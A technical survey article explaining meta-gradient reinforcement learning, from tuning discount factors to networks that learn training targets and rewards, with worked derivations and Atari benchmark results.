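# Reinforcement learning rules discovered by meta-gradients: what the learned inner objectives optimise and how far they generalise

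## How one learning loop writes the objective of another

Meta-gradient reinforcement learning methods use two learning loops. The inner loop trains an agent by a rule, and the outer loop adjusts that rule so that agents trained with it score better. The outer loop can adjust anything from a single number to a neural network that replaces most of a hand-designed learning algorithm.

Learning to learn is a decades-old idea. The version discussed here dates from *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, van Hasselt and Silver, 2018), in which an agent tuned two settings of its own training while it played Atari video games. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) learned an entire training rule from toy environments. DiscoRL, a much larger system of the same kind from Google DeepMind, appeared in *Nature* in 2025. In all of these, people still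 choose the score that the outer loop maximises, but the outer loop determines part or all of the objective that the agent follows.

### What the inner loop does on its own

Reinforcement learning is a class of methods for tasks that require a sequence of decisions. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out its standard parts. An agent observes the state s of its environment and picks an action a. The environment returns a new state and a number, the reward r. The agent's policy π gives each available action a probability that depends on the state. In most of the work described below, a neural network with parameters θ computes those probabilities. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as one game.

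The aim is to collect reward over time, not just at the next step. The return G adds up the rewards from a given moment onward, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks the later ones:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward ten steps after the next one counts for about 90% of its size. With γ = 0.9 it counts for about 35%, and with γ = 0 only the next reward counts.

A value function v(s) is the return that the agent can expect, on average, if it starts from state s and keeps to its policy. Nobody can hand the agent the true values, so it has to estimate them. It could wait for the episode to end and use the return it actually got, which is right on average but noisy. Or it could take one step and fill in the rest with its own estimate for the next state s′:

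v(s) ← v(s) + α[r + γv(s′) − v(s)]

Here α is a learning rate. Training a prediction towards a target built partly from the agent's own later predictions is called bootstrapping. Suppose the estimate for a state is 2, the agent receives a reward of 1, and its estimate for the next state is 3. With γ = 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, and a learning rate of 0.1 moves the estimate from 2 to 2.17. With γ = 0.5, the target is 2.5 and the estimate moves to 2.05. The target changes even though the game and the reward stay the same. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer chooses the target.

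Values alone do not tell the agent how to act. A policy gradient method changes the policy directly, in the direction that raises the expected return. In practice it samples an action, waits to see what follows, and applies

θ ← θ + α(G − v(s)) ∇ log π(a|s)

so that an action which turned out better than v(s) predicted becomes more likely, and one which turned out worse becomes less likely. Subtracting v(s) makes the updates less erratic. An agent that learns a policy and a value function side by side in this way is an actor-critic: the policy is the actor and the value estimate is the critic. The version that Xu and colleagues start from trains both on the same bootstrapped return and adds a small bonus for keeping the policy random.

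The true value function is unknown, so all of these methods train the agent on a proxy, a sampled and bootstrapped return. The closest proxy is not always the best one to learn from. Xu and colleagues point out that discount factors below 1 often give better results, especially early in training, even in problems where far-sightedness is plainly desirable, though too low a value leaves the agent permanently short-sighted. Practitioners were therefore already training agents on objectives that differed slightly from the ones they cared about, but they chose the difference by trial and error, whereas meta-gradients provide a way to compute it.

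### The meta-gradient, with numbers

Write one inner update as

θ′ = θ + αu(θ, η)

where u is the direction in which the update rule moves the agent, given its experience, and α is again the agent's learning rate. The symbol η stands for the meta-parameters, the numbers in the rule that the outer loop may change. In the value example above, η would be γ. An outer objective J(θ′) then scores the agent after its update. The score depends on η only by way of the parameters that η led to, and the chain rule follows that path:

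dJ(θ′)/dη = dJ/dθ′ × dθ′/dη

The meta-gradient is the product of two factors. The first is how much the score changes with the agent's new parameters. The second is how much those parameters change with the rule, which for a single update from a fixed θ is α ∂u/∂η.

In a minimal example, the agent has one parameter, θ = 0, and the outer loop adjusts one number, η = 1. The inner loss, ½(θ − η)², pulls θ towards η. Its slope is θ − η = −1, so one step of gradient descent with α = 0.1 gives θ′ = 0.1. The outer loss, ½(θ′ − 3)², is lowest at θ′ = 3, and its slope at 0.1 is 0.1 − 3 = −2.9. Any rise in η raises θ′ by a tenth as much, so the meta-gradient is −2.9 × 0.1 = −0.29. Since the outer objective here is a loss, the outer loop steps against the gradient, and a step of size 1 moves η from 1 to 1.29.

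The agent moves towards η, and the outer loop shifts η so that this movement brings the agent closer to 3. The inner loss does not contain the number 3, and the outer loop never sets θ. The outer gradient is calculated through only one inner update, and would be different if it were calculated through more.

In a real agent, θ is a large set of network weights, and the agent may update it several times between a change in η and the score. *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) writes the general case as K policy gradient steps followed by an outer objective. This formula covers both the tuning of a discount factor and MAML, a method whose meta-parameters are the agent's initial weights. η can also be small. *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same chain rule to train a coefficient in a policy's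 loss, with one batch of stored data for the inner step and a separate batch for the outer score.

A video game can't be differentiated, so the outer loop has to estimate from experience how a change in θ′ would affect the return. Xu and colleagues do this with a second policy gradient, measured on later play that the inner update did not use. They also use a separate, fixed discount factor for the outer score. Otherwise, an outer loop that tunes γ could raise the score by changing how it is calculated, without changing how the agent plays. A person still has to choose the fixed value, and Xu and colleagues describe this as picking something reasonable that approximates the agent's true objective. The outer objective is therefore also a proxy chosen by people, though it is usually much simpler than the inner objective it shapes.

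### One lifetime, many lifetimes, or memory

A lifetime is the whole training of one agent, from its first parameters to its last update. The 2018 method works within a single lifetime, adjusting γ as the agent learns, in response to its progress in that game. Xu, van Hasselt and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online*, also kept to one lifetime but let a neural network produce the training target. They note that working within one lifetime requires no collection of related environments and no restarts. It also lets the objective change as the agent improves, whereas a fixed rule would have to suit both beginners and experts. However, Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* that the outer loop cannot wait for training to finish, because by then there is no learning left to improve.

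Discovery over many lifetimes has a different aim, which is a rule that somebody can pick up and use again. Oh and colleagues define the best rule as the one that maximises

E over environments, E over starting parameters θ₀, of G at the end of the lifetime

so a rule scores well only if it trains many different agents in many different places. They could not optimise this directly. A lifetime holds far more updates than would fit in memory, and they traced the effect of η through a shorter sliding window instead. After discovery the rule stays frozen, and new agents learn with it from scratch.

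In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) followed the DiscoRL recipe at small scale, using artificial games that needed little compute, each generated by random neural networks. Thirty-two agents trained in parallel under one shared rule, and a new agent replaced each one after 100,000 to 1 million steps. The rule took the agents' actions, rewards and predictions as input and produced targets for the agents to match. Gaspard improved the rule by differentiating through the agents' updates, then froze it and used it to train new agents for 4 million steps each.

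Whether η is learned within one lifetime or across many doesn't depend on its size. A discount factor and a whole network can both adapt within one lifetime, and either could in principle be learned across many. If an agent that adjusts its own rule does well at one game, that is evidence about that agent and that game. The claim for a frozen rule is broader, and the rule isn't corrected if it works badly in a new environment.

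A third arrangement is easy to confuse with discovery because it also trains over many tasks and ends with frozen weights. In Duan, Schulman and colleagues' *RL²* (2016), the agent is a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. Its inputs include past actions and rewards, and its memory persists across episodes of the same task. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm slowly trains the weights so that total reward over the whole series of episodes is high. The network can achieve that only by working out what kind of task it is in, and this fast learning happens in its memory. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019), which uses the same design, notes that this inner learning can continue with the weights frozen. According to *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), the learned procedure's effective learning rate and way of exploring can differ starkly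 from those of the algorithm that trained the weights.

Duan and colleagues tested the idea on slot-machine problems, in which the agent must find the best of several levers by pulling them. With 5 levers and 10 pulls, the network earned 6.7 on average, against 6.6 for the Gittins index, a classical strategy with optimality guarantees. With 50 levers and 500 pulls, it earned 438.9 against the index's 463.7. When they trained the same network to imitate the Gittins strategy, it matched that strategy's score, so the network could represent the better strategy but the outer loop had failed to find it. Weaknesses in learned update rules may likewise come from the outer loop's search.

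*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) calls this family memory-based, as opposed to gradient-based. The agent and its learning algorithm are the same network, so the algorithm can't be extracted for inspection or use elsewhere, as a separate update rule can. Oh and colleagues observe that this ties the algorithm to one agent architecture by construction. Beck and colleagues add that such agents face a hard generalisation problem on tasks outside the range they trained on.

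### Outer loops that do not differentiate

Using the chain rule to improve η has drawbacks over long stretches of training, because storing every intermediate update takes a great deal of memory and the product of many sensitivities tends to vanish or blow up. Several methods therefore improve η by treating the inner loop as a black box.

Evolution strategies try out slightly different meta-parameters, run the inner loop with each, and move towards the ones that scored better. In the toy example, η = 1.1 takes the agent to 0.11, where the outer loss is 4.17605, and η = 0.9 takes it to 0.09, where the loss is 4.23405. Dividing the difference in loss, −0.058, by the difference in η, 0.2, gives −0.29, the same meta-gradient as before, without taking a derivative. Two runs are enough for one meta-parameter. With the thousands in a neural network, the trials have to be random and the estimate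 becomes noisy. Beck and colleagues give high variance and the need for a lot of data as the method's drawbacks.

A likelihood-ratio estimate puts the randomness in the rule's output instead. It applies the policy gradient one level up, with the rule's output as the action and the agent's later performance as the return. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, chose it because their agents learn against opponents who are also learning. A meta-gradient would have to pass through both sides' updates over a lifetime of 100 matches, and small disturbances would grow as it did. The paper's method adds random noise to each change that the rule makes to a policy. It runs four lifetimes from the same starting policies, compares each with the average of the other three, and reinforces the noisy changes that precede better results than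 that average.

Program search represents a learning rule as code rather than as a list of numbers. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026), each candidate is an executable training procedure with its own loss function, and every distinct program counts as a distinct algorithm. The search cannot move between programs in small steps, so it must propose whole programs and keep the good ones. A person can read the best program, which is seldom true of a network's weights.

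### Two questions about a written objective

Whatever method the outer loop uses, it produces an inner objective that no person fully specified. In the toy example this objective is easy to identify because the agent moves towards 1.29, whereas the outer loop's target is 3. A tuned discount factor is nearly as easy to interpret, since it sets how far ahead the agent's return reaches. The objective is harder to identify when η is a neural network, because many different inner targets could raise the same outer score, and the rule had to work only for the agents and environments used during discovery. Researchers have to find out by experiment what the targets mean before they can say much about whether the rule has an objective of its own, a possibility discussed as mesa-optimisation.

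Beck and colleagues write that meta-learning fits a learning algorithm to its training data and may trade generality for efficiency. Gaspard's rule illustrates both sides of this trade. Agents trained with it beat agents trained with the same rule before discovery on all 26 games in the study, including six made by people, such as Lunar Lander and Breakout. On those six, it still fell short of DQN, a standard algorithm designed by hand. Gaspard could not tell whether the rule had been trained on too narrow a range of games or had not been trained for long enough.

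## From tuning the discount factor to learning the whole training target

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers at DeepMind built three systems that change an agent's objective during training. Each leaves less of that objective to its designers than the one before. The 2018 system tunes two numbers in the return. STACX (2020) tunes eighteen numbers across three versions of the agent's loss. In FRODO, from later in 2020, a neural network produces the training target. The researchers tested all three on the same 57 Atari games. Later agents have scored higher, so these results are now useful mainly for comparing each system with its own baseline.

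### How a return changes with γ and λ

In 2018, Xu and colleagues tuned the discount factor γ together with a second setting, λ, which controls how much the agent bootstraps. An agent can use one real reward and then fall back on its value estimate, or it can use two real rewards, or more. The λ-return is a weighted average of all these options:

g = r + γ[(1 − λ)v(s′) + λg′]

Here r is the next reward, s′ is the next state and g′ is the return from that state onward. With λ = 0, the λ-return is the one-step bootstrapped target. With λ = 1, it uses real rewards for as long as the data last. The λ-return varies smoothly with λ, so it can be differentiated with respect to λ, which is not possible with a whole number of steps.

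Suppose that the agent has two steps of experience, with rewards r₁ = 0 and r₂ = 1. It values the state after the first step at v₂ = 0.5 and the state after the second at v₃ = 0. The return is then

g = r₁ + γ[(1 − λ)v₂ + λ(r₂ + γv₃)]

With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, this comes to 0.9 × (0.25 + 0.5) = 0.675. The derivatives are

∂g/∂γ = (1 − λ)v₂ + λr₂ + 2λγv₃ = 0.75

∂g/∂λ = γ(r₂ + γv₃ − v₂) = 0.45

A higher γ raises the return because what follows the first step has positive value. A higher λ raises it because the actual second reward of 1 exceeds the estimate of 0.5 that it replaces. If the second reward had been 0, the derivative for λ would have been −0.45.

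These derivatives enter the meta-gradient through the agent's update. Leaving the critic aside, the agent changes its policy by θ′ = θ + α(g − v₁)∇log π(a|s), so a small rise in γ changes the new parameters by

dθ′/dγ = α × 0.75 × ∇log π(a|s)

The outer loop then takes a separate stretch of play, in which the agent chose action a″ in state s″ and received a return g″, calculated with fixed settings. The policy gradient there is (g″ − v″)∇log π(a″|s″). Multiplying the two gives

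meta-gradient for γ = (g″ − v″) × [∇log π(a″|s″) · ∇log π(a|s)] × α × 0.75

The term in square brackets is a dot product, which is positive if a change that makes the earlier action more likely also makes the later one more likely. Suppose the dot product is 2, the later action turned out 0.4 better than expected and α is 0.1. The meta-gradient is then 0.06 for γ and 0.036 for λ, so the outer loop raises both. A larger return would have reinforced the earlier action more strongly and, judging by the later play, this would have helped.

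Over several updates the calculation gets harder, because a change in γ also alters the parameters from which later updates start. If f is the agent's update, the exact rule is

dθ′/dη = (I + ∂f/∂θ) dθ/dη + ∂f/∂η

The matrix ∂f/∂θ has a row and a column for every weight in the agent's network, which makes it impractical to compute. Xu and colleagues replaced it with a single decay factor and, for Atari, set that factor to zero. Each meta-gradient therefore accounts for the effect of only one update, which biases it towards settings that bring short-term benefits.

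They first tried the method on two prediction tasks with known answers, where each state had its own γ or λ. The first task was a ten-step chain that alternated between a steady reward of 0.1 and zero-mean noise. The best predictor keeps γ high where the reward is steady and low where it is noise. The second task alternated between bottleneck states, which the agent visits often and can value accurately, and scattered states that look alike to it. The best predictor there bootstraps at the bottlenecks and relies on real rewards elsewhere. In both tasks, the learned γ or λ values settled into the expected pattern of highs and lows.

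### Why the outer return keeps its own settings

The outer score uses fixed values, γ′ and λ′, so that the outer loop can't raise it just by changing how it is calculated. Without fixed values, this can easily happen. In *AdaGamma*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to give each state its own discount factor, between 0.9 and 0.999. When they scored the network by the agent's own prediction error, r + γv(s′) − v(s), it could reduce the error by shrinking the term that was hard to predict. On a simulated navigation task, the discount became almost identical in every state, with a standard deviation of 0.0014.

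Testing on held-out data didn't prevent this, and the average discount fell to 0.9000, the lowest value allowed, in all three environments. The agent scored 616 on a simulated humanoid, compared with 5,371 for a fixed discount. Wang and colleagues then scored the network against a longer return, using a separate reference discount that changed slowly. The discounts now varied between states, and the humanoid score rose to about 6,908. Xu and colleagues had used both held-out data and fixed outer settings, and the *AdaGamma* results suggest that the fixed settings are essential.

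The argument for fixing λ′ is similar. With a low λ′, the outer score would depend mostly on the agent's value estimates, which the tuned rule has shaped, rather than on rewards from the environment, as it does with λ′ near 1. In the two prediction tasks, Xu and colleagues set both γ′ and λ′ to 1, and they note that the outer discount could even give a longer horizon than the original problem requires.

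Even with fixed settings, the outer return still depends on the tuned γ, because it covers a short stretch of play and ends with a value estimate that the agent learned under that γ. If the agent will earn 1 point at every step forever from some state, the value of that state is 20 with γ = 0.95 and 200 with γ = 0.995. When the tuned γ is 0.95, an outer return meant to use 0.995 may therefore end with 20 when it should end with 200. This undervalues the distant future and can lead the meta-gradient to lower γ when it should raise it.

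Bonnet, Midgley and Laterre (2022), in *Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function*, demonstrated this on Discounting Chain, a toy problem in which the best choice depends on how far ahead the agent looks. With γ starting at 0.95, standard meta-gradient agents failed to raise it and settled on a short-sighted policy. The problem disappeared when the outer loop used a second value function, calculated with the outer discount. In Snake, a harder game where γ started at 0.8, agents reached the maximum return with or without the second value function, but they learned faster with it. To expose the bias, Bonnet and colleagues started γ too low, so their results don't show how much the bias harmed the Atari agents' performance.

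### What tuning γ and λ achieved on Atari

For Atari, Xu and colleagues started from IMPALA, an actor-critic system in which many copies of the agent play in parallel while a central learner trains on their experience. They trained a separate agent on each of the 57 games for 200 million frames, which took about four hours per game. Each agent had a single γ and a single λ, which changed during training. They chose the outer loop's settings, such as its learning rate, on six of the games and used them for all 57.

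The table gives median human-normalised scores over the games, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human reference score. "Human starts" means that test episodes began from positions sampled from human play. With "no-op starts", which training also used, the agent first did nothing for a random number of steps. The column headings give the discount factor, which is the agent's own γ in the first two rows and the outer γ′ in the last two.

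| What the outer loop tuned | Human starts, 0.99 | Human starts, 0.995 | No-op starts, 0.99 | No-op starts, 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (IMPALA) | 144.4% | 211.9% | 191.8% | 257.1% |
| λ | 156.6% | 214.2% | 185.5% | 246.5% |
| γ | 233.2% | 267.9% | 280.9% | 275.5% |
| γ and λ | 221.6% | 292.9% | 242.6% | 287.6% |

Most of the gain came from tuning γ. Tuning λ alone made little difference on human starts and lowered the score on no-op starts. Tuning both did better than tuning γ alone when the outer discount was 0.995 and worse when it was 0.99.

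The size of the gain depends on the baseline. On no-op starts, tuning γ added 89 points over IMPALA's original discount of 0.99. Xu and colleagues also searched by hand for a better fixed discount. On no-op starts, 0.995 scored 257.1%, 0.998 scored 210.7% and 0.999 scored 153.0%. Tuning γ added 18 points over the best of these, and tuning both settings added 30. The corresponding gains on human starts were larger, at 56 and 81 points.

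The method did not remove the need for a person to choose a discount, because the outer loop's γ′ was still found by hand search. It did make the score less sensitive to that choice on no-op starts, where moving from 0.99 to 0.995 changed the plain agent's score by 65 points but changed the score of the agent with a tuned γ by only 5. On human starts, the same move changed the tuned agent's score by 35 points.

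Changing γ during training also makes the value function inaccurate, because values learned for one discount are wrong for another. Xu and colleagues therefore gave the agent's networks the current γ and λ as an extra input. When they left this input out and tuned only γ, the human-starts median fell from 267.9% to 183%, which is worse than not tuning at all. The extra computation slowed the system moderately, to about 13,000 steps of play per second, compared with 20,000 for plain IMPALA.

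A median over 57 games doesn't show how badly an agent does on its worst ones. Bonnet and colleagues point out that even the best meta-gradient agent of 2022 stayed below human level on Bowling, Solaris and Skiing, where rewards arrive long after the actions that earned them. More recent work has concentrated on such games. For example, *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) tests its agent on ten Atari games that require difficult exploration or long-range credit assignment.

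### What a tuned discount factor means

A tuned γ shows how far ahead the agent's return reaches, but not why the outer loop arrived at that value. A low γ doesn't necessarily mean that only the near future matters in the task.

Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a lower discount can also be a way of coping with limited data. They distinguish the discount that the algorithm uses from the one that defines the task. For one-step bootstrapped learning, they proved that using a lower discount γ in place of the task's discount γₑ is exactly equivalent to keeping γₑ and adding a penalty on large value estimates:

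penalty = [(γₑ − γ) / 2γ] × v(s)²

The equivalence also requires scaling the rewards by γₑ/γ and the learning rate by γ/γₑ. If the task's discount is 0.99 and the algorithm uses 0.9, the penalty is 0.05 × v(s)² and the rewards are multiplied by 1.1. The penalty discourages large value estimates that may reflect chance more than real value. In experiments on 1,000 small random grid worlds, Amit and colleagues found that a lower discount gave more accurate values when data were scarce, even though they measured accuracy with a discount of 0.99. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly concludes that agents learning from stored data need a lower discount when the dataset is small or covers the task poorly.

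A tuned γ of 0.9 may therefore mean that the near future matters most in this game, or that the agent's estimates of the far future are still too poor to learn from. The second explanation would fit a γ that rises during training. Either way, a person can describe exactly how the inner objective differs from the outer one, because the form of the return has not changed.

### Tuning the whole loss

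Zahavy, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm*, extended the method to every setting in the IMPALA loss that has a usable derivative. The loss is a weighted sum of three parts:

L = g_v × L_value + g_p × L_policy + g_e × L_entropy

The value part of the loss trains the critic, the policy part trains the actor, and the entropy part keeps the policy from becoming too predictable. The STAC agent tunes the weights of these three parts as well as γ and λ. Changing a weight alters how fast the agent learns from that part, and the entropy weight, g_e, also controls how much the agent explores.

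STAC's sixth meta-parameter concerns stale data. In IMPALA, the copies that play the game lag a few updates behind the learner. A correction called V-trace weights each step by a ratio: the probability of the action under the current policy divided by its probability under the older one. V-trace caps this ratio at 1, because large ratios make the updates erratic. Meta-gradients work poorly on the cap itself, so Zahavy and colleagues mixed the capped and uncapped ratios, with a coefficient m:

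weight = m × min(1, ratio) + (1 − m) × ratio

For a ratio of 3, m = 1 gives a weight of 1, as in ordinary V-trace, and m = 0.8 gives a weight of 1.4.

The outer loss is the standard IMPALA loss with fixed settings, plus a penalty on changing the policy too much in one update. All the meta-parameters start at 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the inner loss starts almost identical to the outer loss. Each of the three inner loss weights is the corresponding outer weight multiplied by a meta-parameter, so the outer loop can reduce these weights but can't raise them above the values the designers chose.

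STACX adds two auxiliary heads, each an extra policy and value function that shares most of the agent's network. Each of the three heads has its own six meta-parameters, for a total of eighteen. The main head alone plays the game, and the outer loss scores only that head. The auxiliary heads can therefore help only by improving the shared layers. An auxiliary head with a different discount factor, for instance, pushes those layers to represent events over a different time span.

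On Atari, STACX reached a median of 364% after 200 million frames, averaged over three runs per game, against 243% for IMPALA. Two other agents had already reported higher scores with the same amount of play: LASER, with 431%, and MuZero, with 731%. The score generally rose as Zahavy and colleagues let the outer loop tune more of the settings, with or without auxiliary heads. Several of their variants are informative:

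| Variant | Median score |
|---|---|
| IMPALA, nothing tuned | 243% |
| γ tuned | 240% |
| γ and λ tuned, with γ given to the networks as input | 280.6% |
| STACX, with the cap on the ratio tuned as well | 301% |
| STACX, with γ given to the networks as input | about 307% |
| STACX, with two separate mixing coefficients per head | 353% |
| STACX | 364% |

The extra input that had been crucial in 2018 helped the simpler agent but lowered the score of STACX. When only γ was tuned, leaving out this input lowered the score by 3 points, whereas Xu and colleagues had seen a severe drop. Some of the details that make self-tuning work therefore depend on the rest of the agent. Small gaps in the table mean little with three runs per game. *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning* (2021) repeated the STACX experiment and reported a median of about 350%, which rose to about 610% with a different outer objective.

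The method also worked outside Atari. On a set of simulated control tasks, self-tuning raised the mean score from 217 to 389 out of 1,000 when the agent received measurements such as joint positions, and from 108 to 202 when it learned from images. With measurements as input, STACX did worse than STAC because the outer loop needed time to turn down the losses from its auxiliary heads.

Zahavy and colleagues also plotted all eighteen numbers during training. The discount for the main head, which plays the game, returned to the outer objective's value of 0.995. The auxiliary heads' discounts often fell lower, so the lasting differences in time span were in the auxiliary losses. The mixing coefficient stayed near 1 early on and dropped towards the end. These trends recurred across games.

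One variant gave each head two mixing coefficients, one for the size of each correction and one for how far it spreads back in time. The theory guarantees stable learning only if the first coefficient is at least as large as the second. Nothing in the outer loop enforced this condition, but it held 91.2% of the time.

A person can still say what each of the eighteen numbers does, but their combined effect is harder to judge. For example, a lower g_v slows the critic, but how much that matters depends on γ, λ and how the other heads affect the shared layers. Zahavy and colleagues note that the changes in the settings during training do not prove that changing them helped directly, and that the higher scores are the only evidence, and indirect evidence, that it did.

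Researchers still tune settings during training. *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses the 2018 approach to tune a single coefficient. *LLMZero* (2026) instead uses language-model agents to tune the reinforcement learning stage of language-model training. The agents examine training metrics and plots, propose new settings and build a tree of alternative training runs.

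### A network that produces the target

In STACX, people still wrote the formula for the return. In FRODO (Flexible Reinforcement Objective Discovered Online), Xu and colleagues replaced that formula with a neural network that outputs the training target G. The agent trains its critic and policy as an actor-critic would, but uses G in place of the return. The meta-parameters η are now the network's weights.

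The network is an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, and it processes each stretch of experience from the last step to the first. At each step its inputs are the reward, the discount, the agent's value estimate for the next state, and the probability of the chosen action under both the current policy and the older one that generated the data. In principle these inputs are enough to reproduce V-trace or the λ-return, which is also computed backwards. In the published Atari code, the network also receives the agent's internal features, so the target can depend on what is happening in the game as well as on rewards and values.

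The agent makes five updates with the learned target. The outer loop then evaluates the updated agent on a sixth stretch of play, using the standard IMPALA loss with V-trace, and backpropagates through all five updates.

Xu and colleagues had the network produce a target instead of a loss for stability. A target gives the agent's predictions a definite value to move towards, whereas an arbitrary loss can make them diverge. When a rule trains many agents in succession, meta-learning can correct such a failure in a later lifetime, but FRODO has only one. In a comparison on eight games, the version that learned a loss performed poorly on all of them.

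#### Two small tests

Xu and colleagues first checked whether the network could discover known techniques. In Catch, the agent moves a paddle along the bottom of a small grid to catch a falling pellet. It receives 1 for a catch and −1 for a miss, and nothing before that. The inner loop used only three steps at a time, so most of its data contained no reward, and an agent that looks only three steps ahead can't play perfectly. FRODO learned to catch every pellet, so it must have learned to bootstrap, using the agent's predictions about later events in its target. The outer loop used the full return from each episode, which included the distant rewards.

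The other test was a prediction task in which a marker moves randomly along five positions. The reward for leaving on the right is 1, while the reward for leaving on the left switches between 0 and −1 every 960 steps. Without discounting, the correct value of the middle position therefore switches between 0.5 and 0. FRODO's predictions were more accurate on average than those of standard bootstrapped learning with any of the six λ values that Xu and colleagues tried, and they recovered faster after each switch.

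This second result may have occurred because the network had found a rule that handles sudden changes well. But the outer loop kept adjusting the network, with ten rounds of adjustment between switches, so the target may simply have followed the reward. Freezing the network and testing it on a new agent would have distinguished between these explanations. FRODO's design does not require that step, although Oh, Hessel and colleagues took it with their own learned rule in the same year.

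#### The consistency loss

On Atari, the network needed an additional constraint. Xu and colleagues added a term to the outer loss that penalises targets for disagreeing with each other over time:

c × [r + γG(next step) − G(this step)]²

Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and the target for the next step is 2. A consistent target for this step would be 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. If the network produces 4, the squared error is 1.44, and with c = 0.1 the penalty is 0.144. Ordinary returns are consistent in this sense by definition.

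In the eight-game comparison, a weight of c = 0.1 worked best. With c = 0, learning was slower and less stable, and with c = 1 the final performance was much worse.

The constraint also makes the learned targets somewhat more like conventional returns. If the targets were perfectly consistent, each one would equal the discounted rewards up to the end of the stretch plus a discounted final target, and the network would determine only that final target. With c = 0.1, the constraint enforces this form only weakly. The targets in FRODO's best version therefore fall somewhere between unconstrained targets and conventional returns, but nobody has measured how close they are to either.

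#### The Atari results

For the main experiment, Xu and colleagues trained FRODO separately on each of the 57 games for 16 billion frames, 80 times as many as in the 2018 study. At the speed they report, this takes about a day per game. FRODO learned more slowly than IMPALA at first, while the network was still learning a useful target, but later overtook it and finished with a clearly higher median score. That score isn't comparable with the medians for the earlier two systems, because FRODO trained for longer and used a smaller agent network.

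FRODO started slowly because its outer loop had so much to learn. The 2018 agent began with a working return and adjusted two numbers in it. FRODO had to learn a useful return from scratch in every game, while its agent was already training on the network's outputs.

Xu and colleagues measured the squared difference between the network's learned target and the V-trace return on eight games. The two stayed close throughout training in Pong. In the other games they differed substantially, and how the difference changed over time varied by game, so the network was not just slowly relearning the V-trace formula used in the outer loss.

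A large squared difference from V-trace could mean that the learned target uses a shorter horizon, exaggerates every return to speed up learning, or responds to something in the game that no standard return includes. The measurement does not distinguish between these. The critic's output is also harder to interpret, because v(s) estimates the average learned target in FRODO rather than the expected return, as it would under an ordinary algorithm. Only the outer loss, which scores the critic's accuracy after the five updates, ties v(s) to real returns. A person can read the inner objective directly from a tuned γ, but with FRODO they would have to vary the network's inputs, see how the target responds, and repeat this for each game and each stage of training.

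## Learned rewards and learned auxiliary predictions

FRODO's target is hard to interpret because the network's output could represent almost anything. An outer loop can instead keep a hand-designed learning algorithm and adjust the reward that the agent maximises, or a set of extra predictions that it learns alongside its main task. The learned part then has a known role, and a person can inspect it by checking which events earn reward or which signals the agent predicts.

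### Why a designer might give an agent a different reward

The idea of optimising an agent's reward is older than meta-gradients. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, put it in evolutionary terms. Evolution selects animals for reproductive success, but what animals find rewarding is food, water or play. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, restated the idea for people who build agents:

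R* = the reward function R that maximises E[U(h)]

Here h is the history that results when the agent learns from the inner objective R, and the outer objective U is the designer's score for that history. If the search includes the designer's own reward, the best R does at least as well as that reward. It does better only if the agent has some limitation, such as too little time to learn.

Singh and colleagues tested this in a grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent scored a point for each step on which it was not hungry. Drinking scored nothing, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. It learned by Q-learning, which estimates the return of each action in each state, and it usually took the action with the highest estimate. Of 3,240 reward functions, the best gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty. It therefore penalised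 a hungry agent by an extra 0.04 per step for being thirsty, although thirst did not directly affect the score. When a reward function rewarded relief from thirst too highly, agents did not eat often enough.

A second example, from Sorg's thesis, shows a reward that contradicts the designer's preferences. An agent can eat worms, worth 0.04 each to the designer, or fish, worth 1 each. Eating worms is easy because the agent only has to find them and stay there. To eat a fish, it must carry a worm around several barriers without eating it. Fishing pays more per step, but learning to do it takes about 12,000 steps. Sorg searched for the best reward for lifetimes of 1,000 to 50,000 steps:

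| Length of lifetime | Best reward for eating a worm | Best reward for eating a fish |
|---|---|---|
| Under 12,000 steps | Small and positive | Zero |
| 12,000 to 25,000 steps | Large and positive | Large and negative |
| 26,000 steps or more | Large and negative | Large and positive |

In lifetimes of intermediate length, the agent has time to learn to fish but not enough time left to benefit from it, so the best reward penalises fish, even though the designer values them most. In longer lifetimes, the best reward penalises worms, which would otherwise distract the agent from learning to fish. With this reward, fishing became worthwhile in lifetimes of 26,000 steps, whereas an agent trained on the designer's own reward needed 40,000.

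These rewards depend on the conditions of the search. An agent with the best reward for 25,000 steps keeps eating worms however long it lives, and by step 26,000 an agent with the other reward has overtaken it. The best reward also depends on the agent. When Sorg made the agent take random actions more often, it became harder to carry a worm to the fish without eating it, and the best reward led to fishing only at longer lifetimes than before.

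Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, varied how many steps ahead an agent could plan as it searched three corridors for a worm. A bonus for actions that the agent had not taken recently helped at intermediate planning depths. It made no difference to an agent that did not plan at all, or to one that planned at least eight steps ahead, which was enough to find the best route from anywhere.

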